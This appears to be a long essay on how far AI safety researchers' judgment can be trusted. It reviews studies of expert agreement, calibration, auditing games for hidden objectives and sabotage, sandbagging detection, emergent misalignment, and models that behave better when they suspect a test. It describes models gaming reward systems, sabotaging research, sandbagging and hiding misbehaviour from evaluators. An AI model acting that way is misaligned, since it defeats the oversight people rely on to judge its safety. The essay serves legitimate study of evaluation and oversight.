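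The best of the researchers' first guesses were often better than the agents' first guesses, and the agents won by revising theirs. On jailbreaks, for instance, the agents' best score was still no higher than 10 percent after 14 hours but eventually reached 67 percent. However, the agents' early attempts built on one another, and 46 variations on a few themes are easier to beat than 46 independent ideas. We also know which of the researchers' ideas was best only because the team tested them all. Nobody asked the researchers to pick the winner in advance, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance when asked to choose between two methods.

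The study has no group of people who received the same feedback as the agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Those agents too proposed ideas, ran experiments and iterated. Neither study shows how much human judgment would improve with the same number of quick results.

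One proposal does suggest that a researcher had learned a useful pattern. The best human idea for reducing deception was to train the model to answer a question under pressure the same way it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' best method, found among 163 attempts, used the same basic mechanism. The researcher also avoided a popular training method because it had sometimes moved behavior in the wrong direction, and the scoring rule would have reduced the whole score to zero if that happened on even one benchmark.

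But the researcher could have read about much of this. The proposal cites an experiment in which similar training had already reduced sycophancy in the same model. It is also long and gives a reason for nearly every choice, so it doesn't show intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense. Intuition may have led the researcher to that mechanism, but we can't tell from the proposal.

### What a human starting point adds

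If researchers have good taste, their ideas might at least give the agents a better starting point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this with 60 new runs. In 30, the agents had to implement one of the human ideas faithfully before changing it. In the other 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

The researchers then gave five agents on the same jailbreak team five different human ideas, but the variety didn't help. These teams explored a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts as all the teams settled on one family of methods. Teams with no human idea finished with the highest average score, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

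This result is better evidence of the value of a starting point than of the quality of human taste. When an attempt takes half an hour, agents can soon recover from a bad starting point. The study also gave the agents every human idea, including those that had scored zero, whereas a research lead with good taste would try to pass on only the best. Agents in both groups could also read the same survey of published methods developed by human researchers. The paper says the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help.

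Taste could matter much more when experiments take a long time. If each attempt took a month, a team wouldn't have time for 20 of them to recover from a bad start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that some alignment failures will appear only during AI work that lasts for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. For these failures, they suggest training a forecaster to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can save the long runs for the most promising ideas. Researchers now use their intuition to make such predictions.

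People also made some of the most important judgments before the agents started, when they decided what to measure. When the team gave agents only one prompt injection benchmark to improve, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and worsened the score on a third. The agents had improved the score they were given, but it was a poor measure of the problem. The team concluded that it is hard to predict how well a fix will generalize from a given benchmark, so agents should use as many benchmarks as possible.

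Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. The team took four of the agents' methods for reducing deception, from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and had an automated auditor question the resulting models in open-ended conversations. The auditor rated each model's deception from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, the model trained with a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the one trained with the top-ranked method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, too, a mid-ranked method gave nearly all the improvement. Four methods on each of two failures are too few to be sure of the pattern, but the agents' lead over people in benchmark scores may exaggerate their lead in making models safer.

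### Choosing experiments with feedback

The 24 experts in TasteVal did get to learn from their results. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people with research experience related to one of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Some came from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reviewing the relevant research. They then described an experiment in words, and an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results without interpreting them. The expert used each report to design the next experiment, until they had used 40 hours on a single chip.

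AI models took the same role, and the same agent wrote their code. Differences in results should therefore come mostly from which experiments each researcher chose and what they concluded from them, rather than from programming skill. The experts couldn't use AI to help them choose experiments or draw conclusions.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure this skill with a "compute multiplier", which compares how much computing two runs needed to reach the weaker run's final score. If an expert reaches a certain score at the end of the 40 hours and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, because it needed half as much computing. The best expert attempt on each task is the baseline, with a multiplier of 1.

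Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers varied greatly between tasks. The figure is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result using Opus 5.0's results against the experts. Opus 5.5's lead in final score was much smaller, at 14 percent over the best experts, measured from a deliberately weak baseline.

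The experts lost to Opus 5.5, but they did much better than older models. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the best experts could match its final score with about 7 percent of its computing budget, or less than 3 of the 40 hours. The same agent wrote and ran the code for both. Although o1 had been trained on a vast amount of research, it was far worse than the experts at deciding what to try, which is good evidence that they had learned something useful about experiments.

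The result is evidence about the best experts, though, because only the top attempt at each task counted. There were 24 people and eight tasks, so an average of three people attempted each one. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance. Each person made only one attempt, so nobody can say how much of the spread came from skill rather than luck. Still, a relevant background and a literature review were not enough to make everyone perform like the best. Someone deciding whose intuition to trust on a project like this should look at how each researcher's own experiments have gone, because job history alone doesn't distinguish the strong experts from the weak ones.

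The best experts had some habits that others could copy. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much a score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They also usually changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and often combined several training runs into one experiment. According to Nanda, noticing that a result doesn't support a claim is one of the skills that take longer to learn. People were still better at this than the model, although it beat them overall.

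The experts had unusually good conditions for learning. The people whose attempts set the standard proposed an average of about 49 experiments each, or about 38 excluding those they canceled and those a monitor rejected, usually for being too vague. Getting that many overnight results under Perez's routine would take nearly eight weeks. The experts also adapted quickly to the setup. Across all the human runs, the monitor's rejection rate was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten.

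Jaffe and Sherburn had also designed the tasks to give quick feedback. Scoring typically took less than ten minutes, and the score researchers saw predicted the one that counted well. They point out that leading AI research rarely has such a clean signal, and that their tasks don't test whether someone can pick a problem worth solving.

To see how much the signal mattered, they hid the scores and the scoring method on four tasks and had two models try again. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests, as alignment researchers do when they can't measure what they care about, but the weaker model's tests often predicted the real score poorly. No human experts tried the tasks with the scores hidden, so we don't know whether their judgment would have held up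 better. The experiment also had a real score to check the tests against afterward, which researchers don't have on the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

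## What agreement and confidence among safety researchers show

TasteVal's experts saw a score after every experiment. Researchers choosing a project or judging a safety argument usually have no score, so they tend to ask whether other experienced people agree and how sure those people are. Agreement and confidence are easy to observe, but they can substitute for results only if they correlate with being right.

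### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The best evidence on agreement among AI safety researchers comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Nobody knew which proposals would succeed, so the test uses experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. This required measuring how often researchers prefer the same proposals.

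They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. Several rounds of filtering left 135 of the new proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One would test whether a model gets better at attacking its monitoring system after reading transcripts of its own earlier sessions under that system.

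Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored every proposal from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the work of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence about the set as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

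Baig and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement, which is how often two judges of the same items reach the same verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. They compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the pair that the researcher hadn't talked to, so partners who persuaded each other couldn't raise the figure. Guessing would give 50 percent. The number of comparisons, leaving out ties, is in parentheses:

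| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The researchers' first judgments matched in 53 percent of 328 comparisons. The 95 percent range is about 48 to 58 percent, so they may have matched no more often than coin flips would. Discussion didn't help overall. Only the strong-confidence judgments after discussion matched clearly more often than chance, with a range of about 56 to 80 percent. The true ranges are somewhat wider because the same few people made many of these comparisons.

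Strong-confidence judgments were also only a fifth of the total, and one researcher made 30 of the 58. Others agreed with 62 percent of those 30, barely more than the 59 percent for all of that researcher's judgments before discussion. Six other researchers made the remaining 28, and others agreed with 75 percent of those. The last three researchers had no strong-confidence judgments to compare. A colleague's strong confidence may therefore be less informative if that colleague often feels sure, though 28 comparisons are too few to settle this.

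### Where the 77 percent comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate expert performance on their finished test at 77 percent, but the test covers a narrow set of judgments. They kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. They allowed pairs written for different questions, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. That left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the confident researcher on 77 percent of the 85 pairs that didn't produce a tie.

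Most pairs combined proposals from different questions, which often had different raters, so Baig and colleagues sometimes compared one researcher's score with another's. On the 50 pairs where a single researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. But four proposals each appeared ten times, and without them agreement fell to about 70 percent. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 preferred answers. So the 77 percent measures how often safety researchers agree with a few confident colleagues about cases those colleagues found clear-cut.

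AI models did worse even on these. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answers 60 percent of the time. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models hadn't. An author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

Another reader objected that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. That is a good reason not to treat the results as a measure of careful judgment. But judging a proposal after six minutes alone with it is closer to a test of intuition than judging it after a week of thought, and the researchers' preferences at that stage hardly matched.

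The task was also harder than telling good ideas from bad ones, because the filtering had removed most of the weak proposals. Of all the scores the researchers gave, 72 percent were a 2 or a 3. People who agree about the best and worst ideas in a field can easily disagree about which of two middling ones is better. Some of the researchers were judging work outside their own area, and all of them were judging text written by a language model, which may lack the cues they had learned from people's proposals.

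### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
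| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Researchers can correct a misreading or point out a missed paper by talking, but talking can't do much to resolve different empirical expectations, because neither person has the result that would settle the disagreement. These disagreements bear most directly on Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If researchers had all had plenty of clear feedback on how well techniques generalize, their expectations should have moved closer together. Different expectations were the largest single cause of disagreement, which suggests that many researchers hadn't had that feedback, or that each had learned from a different part of the field.

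Researchers can also disagree because they weigh criteria differently, and no experiment could show how much novelty is worth. In one discussion, two researchers ranked proposals. One favored checking whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was the simplest first step. The other preferred a more original idea, and thought the jailbreak proposal only did what the question had asked. Each understood the other's reasons, but their rankings barely changed. Neither had made a mistake, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how good either is at judging research.

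Experts in other fields disagree like this too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), only about 27 percent of the variation in three experts' ratings of AI responses reflected real differences between the responses. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which bear directly on AI safety. The disagreement came from different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress, not from careless use of a shared standard. When one expert gave a high score, others therefore tended to give a low one, and averaging such scores produces a number that represents none of their views.

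If discussion only canceled out random errors, averaging two partners' original scores should work just as well. Baig and colleagues tested this on the strong-confidence judgments made before discussion. Agreement was 59 percent without averaging, 57 percent with it, and 68 percent after discussion. They conclude that discussion adds something new. That is plausible, given how many disagreements came from misreading, but the nine-point rise is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

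### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that two judges each pick it with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right, which has probability p², or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate A is therefore

A = p² + (1 − p)²,

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Low agreement is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks. An agreement rate of 53 percent implies that each judge is right about 62 percent of the time, and a rate of 68 percent implies that each is right 80 percent of the time. Two people who are each right 60 percent of the time agree on only 52 percent of pairs, and a study would need thousands of comparisons to distinguish them from people who are guessing.

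The formula can't account for the 49 percent agreement after discussion, because equally accurate judges with independent errors would agree at least half the time. High agreement also doesn't show that judges are accurate, because under the formula two judges who are each right only 20 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of pairs, the same as two who are each right 80 percent of the time.

The 80 percent figure has a further problem. Baig and colleagues compared each strongly confident researcher with other people who might have had any level of confidence. If the two judges have different accuracies p and q, the agreement rate is

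A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the others were right 62 percent of the time, as the overall figure implies, even a perfect judge would agree with them on only 62 percent of pairs. The observed 68 percent suggests that the others also did better than usual on the pairs where a colleague felt confident. If so, strong confidence was a sign that the pair was easier, not that the confident researcher was a better judge. The sample is too small to rule out 62 percent, but evidence from other sciences supports the same interpretation.

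### When judges share a mistake

The assumption that judges make independent errors is the most likely to fail, because researchers read the same papers, learn from the same mentors and follow the same fashions. A cue that everybody finds persuasive, such as impressive mathematics, might favor the better idea in half of all pairs and the worse idea in the other half. If each judge follows the cue 80 percent of the time, two judges agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of pairs. This is the same rate of agreement as among the confident safety researchers, even though each judge is right only half the time.

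In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts agreed with the majority verdict of their own group of five 75.1 percent of the time on average. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each expert's vote counts toward the majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69 percent of the time. But a six-point difference across 45 pairs is too large to be luck, so the experts were responding to something in common.

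If the experts had been equally accurate and their errors independent, 75.1 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 71 percent of the time. A majority of five such experts would be right on about 85 percent of pairs, or 38 of the 45. The actual majority was right on 22, or 48.9 percent. The pairs were unusually hard, and the experts' tendency to favor mathematical complexity may account for some of the shared error. Anyone who had judged these panels by their agreement would have trusted them far too much.

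TASTE also provides weak evidence of a shared preference. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel, more tractable and more important. The researchers' preferences correlated positively with the models' ratings of novelty, at between 0.36 and 0.51, negatively with their ratings of tractability, and only weakly with their ratings of importance. The models' ratings may be poor, and most of the researchers' answers came from three people. But if safety researchers share a taste for novel ideas over tractable ones, they will agree about proposals without being any better at picking projects that succeed.

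Conversely, people who barely agree can still know something. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) had 48 journal editors and editorial board members sort short descriptions of management research into four tiers. The descriptions gave the question and the theory but no methods or results, and the right answer was the tier of the journal that had published the work. The editors' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa between 0.03 and 0.05 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Yet the editors' majority vote, excluding ties, was right 41.6 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing.

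Averaging many noisy judgments can thus recover information that agreement between any two judges would not reveal. But the vote here was scored against other editors' opinions, so it shows only that a panel can partly predict what its field will publish.

Kappa also allows a rough comparison between safety researchers and peer reviewers. For a choice between two options, kappa is about 2A − 1, where A is the rate of agreement, so 53 percent agreement is 0.06 and 68 percent is 0.36. Gong and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies that found an average kappa of 0.17 among peer reviewers. Safety researchers' first impressions of proposals seem to agree less than peer reviews do, but peer reviewers see finished papers and usually spend far longer on them.

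### Agreement about arguments

Much of the judgment in alignment concerns arguments, such as whether an objection to a safety plan succeeds. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that nobody can settle by experiment, on topics including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. The researchers showed raters a short statement of a position and a critique of it, and asked how good the critique was, rather than which side was right. Raters scored, from 0 to 1, how central the critique's target was to the position, how successfully the critique attacked it, and whether its claims were correct. They also gave an overall score and a few others.

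Four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of the critiques. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues report agreement as an average distance between ratings. On a weighted mix of the scores, a typical rater was 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterward. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.17 away. Only three large disagreements remained after discussion, including one about how to interpret a text and one about how compelling a thought experiment was.

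Some of this improvement is automatic, because the people who discussed the ratings also produced the final average. TASTE's comparison with people outside the discussion is a stricter test. Cooper's own ratings offer a partial check, because she reviewed nearly all of them alone before any discussion, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. She could see language models' verdicts, but thought rereading helped her much more. Haste may therefore explain much of the disagreement between experts.

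These raters agreed with each other much more than the raters in TASTE did, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. One reason for the higher agreement is that the critiques varied more in quality, and many of those written by language models were plainly weak. The raters also used the same detailed rubric, and most of them had worked on the project together, which could have given them the same blind spots.

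But shared opinions can't fully explain the agreement, because the raters sometimes agreed about the strength of a critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is useful for alignment research, where people who will never agree on how likely disaster is can still check whether they agree that a particular argument fails. If they do, their agreement is stronger evidence, because at least one of them had no wish to reach that verdict.

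### When confidence is informative

TASTE gives mixed support to Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence. Before discussion, when confidence comes from a fresh intuition, strongly confident researchers matched other people's preferences 59 percent of the time, with a range of about 47 to 71 percent. That wasn't clearly better than the 56 percent for those with weak confidence. Confidence that remained after a conversation with a colleague did predict agreement, though we can't tell from this sample whether the conversation made the difference.

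The gap between a researcher's two scores also predicted agreement. Among strong-confidence judgments after discussion, requiring a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent, though on only 18 comparisons. For proposals written for different questions, the same requirement raised agreement from 64 to 79 percent. A researcher who thinks one idea is far better than another therefore deserves more attention than one who slightly prefers it. Still, TASTE can show only that colleagues will probably agree, because nobody carried out the proposals.

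*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) could compare specialists' confidence with real outcomes. It used 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Specialists, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own areas and rated each one from 1 (nobody could answer it without running the experiment) to 5 (it was very feasible to answer by reasoning).

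The scientists were right only about 20 percent of the time, but their ratings were a good guide to when they would be right. They correctly answered about 5 percent of the questions they called unpredictable and about 80 percent of those they called predictable. Their confidence and difficulty ratings also tracked their accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration, but strictly speaking, calibration requires stated probabilities, and a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't one. The result shows that higher ratings went with more right answers, a much stronger link than Kahneman found between his own confidence and accuracy as an army assessor.

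AI models, by contrast, were right about 20 percent of the time whether or not they called a question predictable. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the models, like the scientists, did better on the questions the scientists had called predictable. So the scientists had recognized something about the questions themselves, and not just the limits of their own knowledge. The agreement figures in TASTE suggest the same pattern, since the pairs one researcher felt confident about seemed to be easier for everybody.

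The scientists' success may come partly from the format of the questions. About 40 percent were multiple choice, with three or four options, so guessing should get at least a quarter of those right. The score on the "unpredictable" questions was 5 percent, so probably few of them were multiple choice. Someone who rated every question requiring an exact number as unpredictable would appear to have good judgment without knowing any science.

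Even so, knowing which questions are predictable is different from knowing which answers are right. Suppose a scientist faces 100 questions and rates 20 of them predictable and 80 unpredictable. At the accuracies in SciPredict, the scientist gets 16 of the 20 right and 4 of the 80, which gives the overall accuracy of 20 percent. The ratings separate the questions the scientist usually gets right from the rest very well. But they don't show which four of the 20 confident answers are wrong, because all 20 have the same rating.

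People can correctly judge that a question is answerable and still get it wrong. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, most people who answer "ten cents" would also say, correctly, that anyone can work out the price of the ball. Kahneman and Klein's doubts about confidence are mainly about this kind of certainty, and SciPredict does little to remove them.

It does count against the broader claim that experts have no sense of where their knowledge ends. Scientists who work in a subfield see many experiments turn out as expected and many others that don't, so they can learn which kinds of result are predictable even if they never get good at predicting the rest. The weather forecasters Klein admired for refusing questions outside their competence learned their limits in a similar way. Kahneman's financial analysts didn't, because the market seldom showed them clearly that a question about a share price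 had been unanswerable.

Researchers who run hundreds of small alignment experiments learn in the same way as the scientists in SciPredict. When one of them says that nobody can tell how a training run will come out, colleagues should probably believe it and run the experiment. A claim that the outcome is obvious deserves some weight, but one in five of the predictions that SciPredict's scientists made with that confidence was wrong.

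For an overall safety assessment, researchers have no track record of judging whether the question can be answered or of answering it. A whole team might feel sure that it can be answered and agree on the answer while relying on the same untested assumption for both.

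## Whether researchers can read and foresee model behavior

A team can't check its overall safety assessment against the truth, but researchers can check many of their smaller judgments about models. They can test a prediction about what a certain kind of training will do to a model by running that training. When they decide from a transcript that a model is lying, they can compare its claims with the code it wrote.

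### Forecasts made before the result

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found emergent misalignment in 2025 by following up an odd result from an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behavior. They had trained models to write insecure code, and when they asked these models how well they matched human values, the models rated themselves poorly. The team tested whether the low ratings were accurate and found that the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley describes this in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*.

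Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real ones with plausible alternatives. Evans reported that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it a little survey and said he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted the effect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also cites a pre-registered survey of experts, presumably the same one, and takes the experts' failure to predict the results as a sign of how poorly people understand how models generalize.

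The long list protects the survey against hindsight. After the paper came out, many people online said they would have expected the result. One told Evans that it seemed fairly straightforward, and when he heard about the survey, he said he disagreed with the researchers who took it. He may indeed have expected the result, but he hadn't made the prediction in advance. He would also have had to predict the exceptions. For example, the misalignment mostly went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

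A few people compared the result with their earlier expectations. Colin Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, which Mowshowitz counts as correct but too vague to deserve much credit. Another commentator said he would have expected the model to lose ability generally and to slip hacks into its coding work. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome, and thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that models learn different kinds of good behavior as a single bundle.

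The survey is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it looks, because the team ran it on a result that had already surprised them. If a perfectly calibrated researcher gives each of 200 results a 5 percent chance, about ten of them should happen. Those ten will make the most interesting papers, and anyone who surveys the researcher about only those ten will find ten failures. A fairer test would collect predictions before anyone knows which experiments will have surprising results.

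*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* tested how well researchers could predict the results of six new experiments. The questions proposed for the project included whether models can learn to predict the effects of fine-tuning, and whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes its behavior. For each experiment, three or four researchers, including the person about to run it, predicted the main findings. Weighted by importance, 39.8 percent of their predictions were right, 27.6 percent were partly right and 32.6 percent were wrong. With half credit for partly right predictions, the researchers scored 53.6 percent, in the middle of the range for ten leading AI models (48.0 to 61.2 percent).

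How much skill these predictions show depends on how well an uninformed guesser would have done. Still, if a third of informed predictions are wrong, surprising results are common in alignment research, and a reviewer who distrusts results only because they are unexpected will distrust a lot of sound work.

Researchers may also fail to apply a pattern they know about. Evans described a case that came to light in 2026, after emergent misalignment was already well known. Anthropic trains some "helpful-only" models, which also answer harmful requests, to measure how dangerous a model without safeguards would be. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody had intended. According to Evans, people had been using the models to develop the next generation without realizing it. The tendencies are easy to explain afterward, since a model that learns to help with every kind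 of bad act may generalize to a somewhat bad character.

Even researchers who study emergent misalignment closely can misread it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could switch models between misalignment and alignment repeatedly. They concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied, while *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* calls it robust and offers new datasets that produce it more consistently. Both could be right if misalignment is easy to cause but its strength and persistence depend on details that look trivial. In that case, a researcher could correctly predict that a dataset will cause misalignment without being able to predict how much.

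### Goals hidden on purpose

When an investigator finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be fine, or the investigator may have missed a problem. Ordinary work seldom shows which is true. Auditing games solve this by having one group plant a problem and another group look for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers during training. For example, it had learned that these systems supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. One team is too few to prove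 that access made the difference, but the result is a reason to be wary of judgments about a model based only on conversation.

A planted answer provides the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. The investigators soon learn whether they were right, and if they were wrong, they can go back through the evidence and find the cue they missed. An organizer can also plant many different problems, so investigators practice on more cases than they would meet in years of ordinary work.

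The second half of *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* was an auditing game in which people examined research projects rather than a model's character. A researcher played a dishonest AI and steered some projects to false conclusions. Twenty-five auditors received full records of honest and corrupted projects and had 90 minutes for each. They knew that half of the projects they saw would probably be corrupted, and they could use AI assistants and rerun experiments.

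The auditors did little better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.59 (95 percent interval 0.37 to 0.77). Their early impressions, after the first 30 minutes, were even closer to chance at 0.51, though the sample is too small to show that the extra hour helped. The best AI auditors scored about 0.74 even though they couldn't run experiments, but that lead could also be due to chance.

The auditors learned the correct answer after each audit, but nobody completed more than ten, far less practice than fire commanders need to develop their expertise. The game shows that people with varying levels of safety experience start out bad at this task, but not how good they could become.

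Games can also teach the wrong amount of suspicion. If an estimate of at least 54 percent counts as a flag, the auditors flagged 51 percent of audits of corrupted projects and 31 percent of audits of honest ones. Suppose auditors flagged at the same rates outside the game, where only one project in 100 was corrupted. Out of 10,000 projects, they would flag 51 of the 100 corrupted ones and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 1.6 percent of their flags would be correct. An auditor who was well calibrated in the game would need to be much less suspicious at work.

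The UK AI Security Institute used another auditing game in 2025 to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The investigators couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Jordan Taylor, who led that work, nevertheless thinks current oversight is fairly good. In an informal 2026 post, he wrote that investigators can usually find a hidden goal that people have designed into a model, if the model is aware of the goal. He added that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

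The main doubt about all these games is whether planted problems resemble natural ones. Organizers can plant only problems they have thought of, and nobody had thought of emergent misalignment before researchers observed it. An investigator who has found fifty planted goals has learned to recognize planted goals, and that skill will carry over to goals that arise by accident to the extent that both kinds leave the same traces. So far, researchers have few confirmed natural cases to compare with the planted ones.

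### When the next model breaks the pattern

Researchers who do learn how a model behaves may have to start again within months. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work. In a later round, UK AISI saw almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, so anyone who had learned to expect refusals from Claude models would have been wrong about both.

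Models from one developer also differed in the later round. The institute placed models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Opus 4.6 continued 3 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, and Mythos Preview 7 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did. A forecaster who extrapolated from the two older models would have underestimated the rate for Mythos Preview and overestimated it for Opus 4.7.

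The LessWrong author peralice wrote that models often don't stop cheating on a task when it is obvious that someone is testing them. Within four days, this generalization had clearly failed for a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line telling the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 percent to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used the most telling change from the earlier post, so the effect may be smaller in general.

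When Chen and colleagues forecast emergent misalignment, they found that the outcome depended more on the choice of training data than on the choice of model. This helps explain why a formula fitted to weaker models still worked on stronger ones. A researcher's sense of which datasets are dangerous may therefore stay accurate across several generations of models, even if their sense of how a particular model behaves does not.

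Evans told 80,000 Hours that the original insecure-code data had much less effect on weaker models than on GPT-4o, one of the strongest models available to his team. He suspects that a model can generalize from slipping vulnerabilities into a naive user's program only if it understands why doing so is bad. Someone who had tried the data only on weak models would have concluded that it was nearly harmless. Other datasets do cause misalignment in weak models, perhaps because the harm in them is easier to recognize. If Evans is right, a pattern carries over when the old and new models understand the data in the same way, but can fail when the new model understands more.

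Specialists also misjudge how fast things will change. In May 2026 the institute described how AI systems might become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening. The team had the direction right, but some of these properties were weakening faster than it had anticipated.

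### Behavior that changes under test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it, can corrupt the feedback itself. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that it had risen from 1 or 2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

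Suspicion alone does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. The trouble starts when it behaves better. Suppose two models have exactly the same tendencies but differ in how often they recognize a test:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it suspects a test | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaves when it suspects nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Suspects a test during testing | 50% | 90% |
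| Misbehavior that researchers measure | 16% | 4.8% |

The last row is the average of the first two, weighted by how often the model suspects a test. For the newer model, that is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. The measured rate has fallen by more than two thirds, but either model would misbehave 30 percent of the time with a user it didn't suspect of testing it. A researcher who watched these scores improve would reasonably believe that the new training had worked. But the test itself would be prompting the good behavior that seemed to confirm this, much as the physician gave his patients typhoid by examining them.

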